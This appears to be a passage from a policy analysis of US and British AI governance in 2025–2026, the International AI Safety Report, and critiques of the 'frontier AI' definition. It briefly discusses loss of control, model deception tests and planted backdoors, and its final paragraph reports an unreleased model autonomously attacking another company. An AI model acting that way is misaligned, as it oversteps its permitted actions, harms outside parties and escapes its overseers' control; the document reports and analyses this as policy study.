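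The 2025 plan went further on biology than Biden had. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework, and suggested that suppliers could attest that they did. The 2025 plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

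The plan brought control back as a research subject. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produced a given output), control and robustness. Its stated reason is that armed forces can't easily use a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

The misinformation framing fared worst. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, although CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

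### State laws and the cyber order

In May 2025, while officials were drafting the plan, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it after a compromise fell through, was mainly concerned about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Catastrophic risk had little influence on the vote, but the result left California free to enact SB 53 that September.

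The Action Plan took a milder line, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money but not to interfere with "prudent laws". Trump went further in an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results. He also wanted the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress to preempt state AI laws generally.

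Trump's next major order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt with AI models themselves. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from his "largely hands-off approach". The order creates the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong to it, using classified benchmarks of their cyber capabilities. Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

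Trump was due to sign a version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Yet Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be true if the access period was the main change.

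Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Both the May draft and the final order rule out mandatory licensing.

### Seven framings in six documents

In the table, "dropped" means only that a framing is absent from that document. There is no particular reason for an order about state laws to mention pathogens, so a whole row is better evidence of whether a framing survived than a single cell.

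| Framing, with its 2023 wording | Order 14179, January 2025 | Vance in Paris, February 2025 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | State-law order, December 2025 | Cyber order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse: "(CBRN) weapons" | Dropped | Dropped | Kept: "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Kept: "(CBRNE) weapons" | Dropped | Dropped |
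| Cyber misuse: "offensive cyber operations" | Dropped | Dropped | Kept: "cybersecurity" | Kept: "cyberattacks" | Dropped | Kept: "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Loss of control: "evasion of human control" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Reworded: "AI control systems" | Dropped | Dropped |
| Bias and discrimination: "discrimination and bias" | Reworded: "ideological bias" | Reworded: "ideological bias" | Dropped | Reworded: "top-down ideological bias" | Reworded, as false results that a state law might require | Dropped |
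| Misinformation: "disinformation" | Dropped | Reworded: "authoritarian censorship" | Reworded: "censorship" | Dropped: "eliminate references to misinformation" | Reworded, as a danger of censorship | Dropped |
| Compute reporting: "a quantity of computing power" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped, but "location verification" for chips | Dropped | Dropped |
| Rivalry with China: "our competitors" | Reworded: "global AI dominance" | Reworded: "authoritarian regimes" | Reworded: "adversary AI systems" | Reworded: "People's Republic of China" | Reworded, as a race with adversaries | Reworded: "theft by adversaries" |

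Some of these codes are debatable. The CAISI statement calls for checks on "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, which is close to the deception that worried safety researchers. But the suspected cause is a foreign developer planting a backdoor, so it seems wrong to code this concern as loss of control.

Cyber misuse survived the 2025 policy change best, and biological misuse survived nearly as well until 2026. Rivalry, which earlier documents mentioned only in passing, became the main theme. No later document restored compute reporting, the part of Biden's order that most depended on the legal instrument.

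### Why some framings survived

National security explains most of the table, but not the omission of loss of control. Defence and intelligence agencies have dealt with weapons and hacking for decades, and neither party objects to guarding against them, whereas discrimination and misinformation had become partisan subjects. Biden's order listed evasion of human control beside weapons and cyberattacks as a serious risk to security, and a system that deceives its operators should worry a general at least as much as a regulator, yet Lutnick left loss of control off his list.

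Security concerns also do not easily explain why compute reporting ended. An administration worried about theft by China could have used reports on who held the most advanced models and how well they protected them. Security concerns seem to help explain which dangers stayed in federal documents, but not which duties did.

Another explanation is that framings survive when a government institution already works on them. The AI Safety Institute had staff who could test models, and it had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Closing it would have meant losing the staff and the agreements, so officials had a reason to rename it and keep the work. By this explanation, bias should also have survived, because NIST covered it in its AI Risk Management Framework, which Biden's order cited in its passage on civil rights. But NIST's involvement did not protect that material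 once the White House wanted it changed.

The June 2026 order is also hard to explain by institutional home, because the cyber misuse framing survived even though responsibility for it moved to other agencies. The order gives the decision about cyber capabilities to the NSA and a clearinghouse for software flaws to the Treasury. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST's director, but the order doesn't name CAISI, which had been testing models for the government under different names.

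A third possibility is that companies carried the vocabulary across the change of government. Developers had written biological and cyber risks into their own safety policies, and they kept using the word "frontier". An administration that wanted their voluntary cooperation would naturally use their terms. But in July 2023 seven companies had also promised the White House to test for bias and for a model's ability to copy itself. If industry use were enough, bias and self-replication should have lasted as framings too.

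None of the three explains very well why loss of control dropped out of executive documents. Lutnick's word "demonstrable" suggests that the kind of evidence available also mattered. In mid-2025 an official could point to actual hacking and to a long history of chemical weapons, while the case for loss of control still rested mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts. If that was the reason, the framing should return to executive documents once officials have incidents to cite. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested against later events. Meanwhile, loss of control survived in California's SB 53 and returned to federal legislation in July 2026 with a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

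These explanations also overlap, so one change of president isn't enough to separate their effects. The old institute chose to build its tests partly because security agencies cared about the results, and companies signed agreements with it partly because they ran similar tests themselves.

### The British comparison

Britain is a partial comparison, because its institute changed its name without a change of government. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Labour had been in office since the previous July. The institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle described this as a sharper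 focus and said the institute's work would not change.

The British selection is close to the one Lutnick made almost four months later, so it didn't require a change of ruling party, which favours the national-security explanation. But the two cases aren't independent. Kyle spoke three days after Vance, and both countries had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. A British minister who wanted good relations with Washington had reason to drop the word "safety", whatever he thought of it.

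The two countries differ on loss of control. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund for keeping advanced AI systems reliably under human control. So a government could adopt the security label and still work on loss of control. The difference may come from the people, since the British body still had a large staff who regarded loss of control as a central risk, and its government had not told it to limit itself to what it could already demonstrate. This gives some support to the institutional explanation, at least where ministers do not interfere with the institution.

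### The same word with another purpose

The test's main limit is that a word can stay while the reason for using it changes, and "bias" is the clearest case. Suppose again that an employer's model marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Under Biden's order, that was a harm for agencies to prevent. In the 2025 documents, "bias" usually means political slant that a developer has put into a model, and efforts to correct results across groups are one suspected source. In December, Trump treated a state law against discrimination as part of the problem. Both administrations wanted AI without bias, but they could have given that employer opposite instructions.

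The word "frontier" stayed in use, but its meaning changed. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump also signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), which says the United States must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and get other countries to adopt its technology. The order treats frontier models as something to build quickly and sell, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had used the word to mark models that might need restrictions.

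The Action Plan gives the tests a second purpose. It justifies evaluating American frontier models partly because their risks are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". A test of whether a model helps with pathogens can be identical under either justification, but the same result may lead to a different decision about release.

The June 2026 order made danger part of the legal meaning of "frontier" again. A model qualifies because of what it could do to computer systems, not because it is more advanced than other models. The definition is narrower than the one from July 2023, and the threshold is secret, so developers have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

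A policy's purpose can also remain after its wording is dropped. Biden's order used compute to identify upcoming models. The 2026 order does not mention compute and requires nothing from developers. But a company that joins its scheme gives the government the model itself to examine, which Biden's reporting duty did not require.

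## The International AI Safety Report and the experts behind it

In the week President Biden signed his AI order, governments meeting at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but the report project is still running. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start, and its three main editions appeared in May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026. None of them recommends specific policies, so the report is a useful test of whether experts can keep a problem definition in use among governments without campaigning for a law.

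### What makes experts a community

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
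- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help;
- tests of validity, meaning their own criteria for weighing evidence;
- a policy aim, pursued presumably because they think it will make people better off.

A common faith in scientific method isn't enough. Haas points out that people who have it can still read ambiguous data in different ways.

Haas argued that these groups matter most when governments are uncertain. Suppose an official has to negotiate a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If she doesn't understand how the damage happens, she can't work out what her country should want. She can't learn this from raw measurements, so she needs somebody to explain the process, and that explanation will influence what she takes the national interest to be. Haas added that officials often don't look for such help until there is a crisis.

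He also set limits on the theory. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. Powerful states can also ignore a consensus they dislike.

Two decades later, Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the concept had hardly developed and that most studies covered single groups of scientists. The four marks are probably safer to use as questions than as a proven theory. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, place epistemic communities in the problem stream of Kingdon's model. In their account, instrument constituencies devise the policy tools and coalitions fight over which to adopt. The same person may belong to more than one of these groups.

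### How the Report is made

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition, appeared six months after the Bletchley summit. It had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by the participating governments and organisations. The first full edition was *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the second was *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

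| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Paris |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | New Delhi |

The chair and the writers control the text. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then senior advisers, companies, civil-society groups and the panel reviewed a combined draft. The writers adopted comments where they thought it appropriate. A government's nominee could object to a sentence but had no power to remove it.

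The project depends on Britain for much of its administration. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the British government commissioned the 2026 edition. The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute and gets help from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. The Crown owns the copyright. Bengio says it was important to him that Britain agreed to give the writers complete independence.

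He kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, although it cited company research. From January 2025 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. Work on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests, including an abstract-reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note that told readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the risk assessments.

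Later that year he began publishing shorter updates. In October, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risk, cyber security and oversight. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and concluded that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

### A definition without a recommendation

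The Report covers most of what Rochefort and Cobb listed as parts of a problem definition, including remedies, but it leaves the choice of policy to governments.

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI. Its interim edition concentrated on systems at least as capable as the leading ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. This is close to the capability test that the British government used for "frontier AI" at Bletchley. The report also counts a model as general-purpose if it performs many tasks within one scientific field. It therefore includes models that predict the structure of proteins, whereas the EU AI Act leaves the status of some biological models unclear. The report excludes narrow systems, although the interim edition mentions biased hiring decisions as one harm they can cause.

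The International AI Safety Report then sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories resemble Stone's causal stories. Malicious use is a story of intent, and a malfunction falls somewhere between mechanical cause and inadvertence. Systemic risks, which in the Report arise from widespread deployment (the EU Act uses the term differently), look more like inadvertence. For example, an employer who stops hiring junior writers because a model does the work acts on purpose but isn't trying to weaken the labour market.

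Each cause makes some remedies look more natural than others. If people misuse models, developers can refuse certain requests or check who is asking. Developers can address malfunctions with better training and testing. These measures do little about falling demand for junior writers, which is more a matter for governments.

The Report also covers remedies. Every edition has a long part on managing risk, and the interim report describes technical methods that "developers can employ and regulators can require". These are options that a minister could turn into law. Some passages come a little closer to recommendations. The interim report concludes that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The January 2025 edition lists questions that researchers agree are worth answering, including what "sensible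 risk thresholds" would be, which assumes that thresholds are a good idea.

The same edition introduced the phrase "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the harm. This framing is fair to both sides, but it also makes waiting a decision that somebody has to defend, which helps anyone who wants governments to act on forecasts.

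### From thirteen risks to eight

The three categories have stayed the same in every edition, but their contents have not.

| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; disinformation; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
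| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; AI divide between countries; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; AI divide in research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The first two editions each covered thirteen risks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cut the list to eight by concentrating on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain that careful analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited. In a footnote, they list bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as subjects covered in the 2025 edition but not in this one. They also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and the AI divide.

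The reason explains some of these cuts better than others. Bias, such as a model marking down job applicants from one ethnic group, had a section in 2024 and 2025, but the 2026 edition leaves it to other assessments. One could argue that bias no longer needed this kind of treatment, because the January 2025 edition had listed biased outputs among the well-established harms. But the 2026 edition still covers scams and fake intimate images, which were on the same list. It also covers unreliability and all the security dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed in July 2023.

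Within each category, the International AI Safety Report mostly begins with harms that people have already suffered and ends with those that rest on experiments and forecasts. Malicious use runs from fake content to biological weapons, and malfunctions run from false medical advice given by a model to loss of control. Readers can see that the evidence gets thinner, but listing loss of control alongside fraud makes it look like an ordinary subject for policy.

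The evidence on the risk of biological weapons has changed most. In May 2024 the International AI Safety Report found "no strong evidence" that existing systems posed this risk. By January 2025 a system had sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company had raised its rating of the risk from low to medium. By February 2026 several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

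Some of that is new evidence, and some is a change in the burden of proof. The 2024 edition looked for signs that models helped, while the 2026 edition cites developers who couldn't show that their models did not help. A sceptic could accept every fact in the 2026 edition and still think the case unproven, since most of the disagreement is about how much certainty a government should ask for. Haas would put that question under tests of validity.

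### One community or several

The contributors agree that people will enjoy AI's benefits fully only if somebody manages its risks, but few people would dispute this, so it doesn't distinguish the group. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, recorded his concern that the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative" and could leave readers thinking that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. His are the only objections printed in that edition, but panel members could choose whether to have their views noted, so the others' silence doesn't prove that they agreed.

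Causal beliefs are the weakest of the four marks. The experts disagree about whether training larger models will keep producing better ones, and therefore about whether progress will be slow or extremely rapid. In January 2025, some thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly probable but worth attention because the result would be so bad. The International AI Safety Report lists all three views in its summary without giving the number of experts who hold each, so two ministers could quote the same sentence to support opposite budgets.

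The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned publicly about losing control of AI. They also include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many such warnings, and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Others question the Report's idea of safety altogether. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems of people and machines. Dobbe points out that reliability is related to safety but not the same. A hospital's model can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a death if tired staff have stopped checking its answers. He was later listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition.

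The interim edition tested validity with six criteria. A good source should be original, engage with earlier work, answer objections in good faith, describe its methods, admit their limits and have been influential among scientists. The writers also put an asterisk beside references that come mainly from AI companies. The criteria are sensible, but the first five would suit a journal in almost any field, and the sixth favours groups whose work is already well known. They don't settle how much weight to give a laboratory study of a model's deception as evidence about models that nobody has built. In this respect, they are close to the common faith in method that Haas considered insufficient.

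A common policy aim is formally absent, because the contributors agreed not to recommend policies.

So the group as a whole looks more like a forum than an epistemic community, but it contains a smaller network that comes much closer to Haas's definition. Bengio, Ben Garfinkel and Paul Christiano co-wrote the May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, and all have worked on the Report. Markus Anderljung and at least three of his co-authors on the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation informally reviewed the 2026 edition. The two papers set out the same causal belief (dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly), the same way of checking it (tests before release) and the same policy aim.

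Such a network gains a good deal from taking part in a forum, because a list of dangers carries more weight with a minister when economists, sceptics and a Chinese nominee have worked on the text around it. The sceptics also benefit, because the writers have to state how little is known, and do so more often than most campaigners would.

The 2026 Report's narrower scope makes this arrangement harder to maintain. Haas expects governments to rely on experts most where uncertainty is greatest, and the Report now concentrates on those questions. But its experts are also most divided on them, and in his account the decision becomes political when experts are divided.

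### The summits after Bletchley

Only the first summit, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, had "safety" in its title. The later ones were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

At the Seoul summit, little changed except the title. Ministers issued a statement that counted a model's ability to evade human oversight among the severe risks, and they agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. The Paris declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it did too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice. Britain was running the Report's secretariat at the time, so it was supporting the experts' work while rejecting the summit's text. In New Delhi, the United States and China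 endorsed a declaration that called in general terms for secure and trustworthy AI.

Ministers from Britain and the next host country have written forewords to every edition. In 2025 Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and argued that nobody would adopt it without safety. In 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw of India tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. He also wrote that the edition reviewed the concentration of power, though it has no separate section on that subject. Each host was willing to launch the report but described the problem in terms closer to its own policy.

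The same 30 countries nominated experts for the first two editions. Only the United States is missing from the third, and Bengio confirmed that the country had declined to support that edition. The American nominee for the earlier editions, Saif Khan, worked at the Commerce Department. The January 2025 text was finished more than six weeks before President Trump took office, so the 2026 edition was the first that his administration could choose whether to support.

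The loss is easy to miss because the published text refers only to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". In their announcement, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the exact figures as 29 nations and three organisations. China is on all three lists. A nomination is not an endorsement, and every edition carries a disclaimer to that effect. When a newspaper writes that 30 countries "back" the Report, those countries have only nominated someone to comment on it.

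### Citation and influence

A government may cite the Report in a speech or a law, but the Report has influenced that government only if the government would otherwise have acted or thought differently.

The International AI Safety Report came too late to have influenced much early AI policy. EU negotiators agreed the AI Act's rules on systemic risk in December 2023, and Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, both before the Report's interim edition came out. The compute thresholds and the main list of dangers are also older than the Report. Bengio and colleagues note that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but many leading developers had already promised such frameworks at the Seoul summit, so the Report was recording a practice that others had started.

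The EU's Code of Practice is the best case for the Report's influence on policy, because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the Report, chaired another, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, co-chaired a third. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first two editions, and Rishi Bommasani, a member of the writing group, were vice-chairs. The final Code made loss of control one of its four specified risks. Haas expects influence to last when experts gain positions in the bodies that make or apply policy, which is roughly what happened here. But these people would have brought much the same views to Brussels if the Report had never existed, so the overlap is better evidence that the network had influence than that the Report did.

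Bommasani and Scott Singer were the lead writers of the 2025 report on frontier AI that California Governor Newsom had requested. Singer also joined the International AI Safety Report's writing group for the 2026 edition.

Haas and his colleagues tested for influence by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't. The American withdrawal allows a crude version of that test. Five months after the 2026 edition appeared without American support, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which adapts its definition from California's statute. The definition seems able to spread without the Report, at least in the United States, although a large share of the Report's authors are still American.

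### The climate panel and the UN panel

People often compare the Report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the United Nations (UN) has since created an AI panel. Governments have very different roles in the Report, the IPCC and the UN panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | Two UN agencies, 1988 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
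| Mandate | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Climate science, impacts and responses | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Governments' control of the text | Nominees comment; writers decide | Delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Members serve in a personal capacity |
| Main reports | Yearly | Every five to seven years | Yearly |
| Support | British secretariat, with Mila | Trust fund of voluntary contributions | UN secretariat and voluntary contributions |

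Line-by-line approval is slow and lets every government try to weaken a sentence, but a government that has accepted the sentence finds it awkward to dispute the science later in negotiations. No government has accepted any sentence in Bengio's Report in that way. Without line-by-line approval, his team could publish within six months of its mandate and include views that some governments would have removed. That seems a reasonable trade for a technology that can change substantially between the last draft and publication.

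A government that approves a body's reports can still leave it. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, whose summaries American delegates had helped approve for decades.

The UN panel draws on a broader membership than the Report, since every UN member state can vote on the panel's 40 experts. Like the IPCC and the Report, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against the list of the panel's first members.

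Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed their report's scope partly because the UN panel can cover the wider effects of AI on society. But they published the report on 3 February 2026, and the General Assembly didn't appoint the panel's members until later that month. For a while, a government that wanted an international assessment of bias in general-purpose AI had to go back to the January 2025 edition.

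## Objections that the frontier definition favours industry and hides other harms

Critics objected to the frontier definition long before the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias. They say it favours the leading AI companies, draws attention away from harms people already suffer, misidentifies where the danger lies, and presents speculation as fact. Some of these complaints concern the definition that Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, so a different wording might answer them. Others concern what governments and companies did with it, and would probably apply to any successful definition.

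### Who gains from it

Before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe made a version of the charge of regulatory capture, which is that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In a post that Making Science Public reproduces, he added that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary".

Industry can capture regulation here without much lobbying. Under the July definition, whether a model is frontier AI depends on what it could do, preferably judged before release. At that point the developer has the model, the test results and most of the people who understand them, so an official applying the definition has to ask the company. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) argue in *Creating certainty where there is none* that talk of urgency makes this worse. An emergency needs somebody who can act at once, and the industry is the obvious candidate when it is also the source of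 the warning.

Rules can also hurt rivals. A large company can spread the cost of tests and audits over billions of dollars in revenue that a start-up doesn't have. Caution about publishing model weights mostly affects companies that give their models away, which compete with companies that sell access. Free-market critics share this worry. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants big AI companies to build as fast as they can but not to form a "government-protected cartel".

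The usual reply is that the revenue and compute tests in laws such as SB 53 spare small firms. This answers the objection about start-ups fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for a large company that publishes its model weights or a small one that builds on them.

Defenders also point out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they had captured the process. Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't control the legislature, but weak evidence about whether the definition suits them, because a company can like a definition and still object to the duties attached to it. After the veto, California dropped the heaviest duties and kept the compute threshold, and Anthropic's private draft reuses much of the resulting law.

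AI companies do not all want the same thing, and a definition that treats the spread of models as a danger suits some of them better than others. In July 2026 Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

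The definition makes governments depend on developers because it relies on judgements about unreleased models. A government can reduce that dependence without changing the wording by employing its own testers, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The burden on rivals comes from the thresholds and duties that legislators add, rather than from the definition.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

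A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that systems already used in policing and job interviews are inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that may never exist distracts from these problems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a related complaint about money and recruits, which people on the safety side dispute.

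The claim about attention can be tested, unlike most of this debate. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

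On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

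In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or jobs. It is weak evidence about governments, because a survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a new institute can hire a limited number of people.

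Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at public debate in Sweden instead. They searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three researchers sorted these by main argument. Thirty-one concerned short-term risks, such as racial bias in police software, 11 concerned long-term or existential risks, and 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more.

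Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, one mathematician wrote four, and politicians wrote none. The sample is small and leaves out ordinary news coverage. One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample, arguing in its title that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, though a colleague coded that article. Still, if talk of catastrophe had dominated the Swedish debate, it should have been visible in this sample.

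Funding did not simply shift from current harms to frontier risks either. On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included AI's current harms. Warnings of extinction also may not hold people's attention well enough to draw much of it away from other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

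The crowding out of other harms is easier to find in specialised bodies. The EU's Code of Practice and the 2026 International AI Safety Report both dropped discrimination when their drafters narrowed the list of risks. But Biden's order used the frontier definition in one clause and dealt with discrimination in many others, so the same government can do both. The definition excludes biased hiring on purpose, and this crowds out the issue only if nobody else is assigned to deal with it.

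### Models, or the places where people use them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection to the definition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that governments should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and focus mostly on how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A criminal gathers facts about an employee from her social media profiles, asks a model for a persuasive email, and uses the password she gives away. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which could just as well come from a marketing department. Developers can't train it to refuse such requests without blocking honest users, but letting it answer them helps criminals. So Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in email filters,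 browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the points where people buy materials and order DNA.

Anderljung and colleagues had concluded from the same problem that developers should sometimes restrict who gets the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions can make things worse by concentrating power in a few companies and depriving defenders of good tools.

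*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, develops this argument. It argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The July definition raises the first two concerns, since it covers models that "could" be dangerous and leads to duties for developers as well as criminals. Whether a measure bypasses normal lawmaking depends on the government. Biden used a national-defence power, whereas California passed a statute.

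Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can set such risks apart and then give them low priority. The asteroid example seems a better argument for testing than against it, since astronomers learned the answer only by continuing to observe it.

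The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with this view. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They also thought that controlling AI, even if its goals were wrong, didn't seem "particularly hard". Ten months later an unreleased OpenAI model carried out what the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the first widely reported autonomous cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. No customer had deployed that model. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a badly behaved system to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it in higher-stakes ones, but this model harmed an outside company at that early stage.

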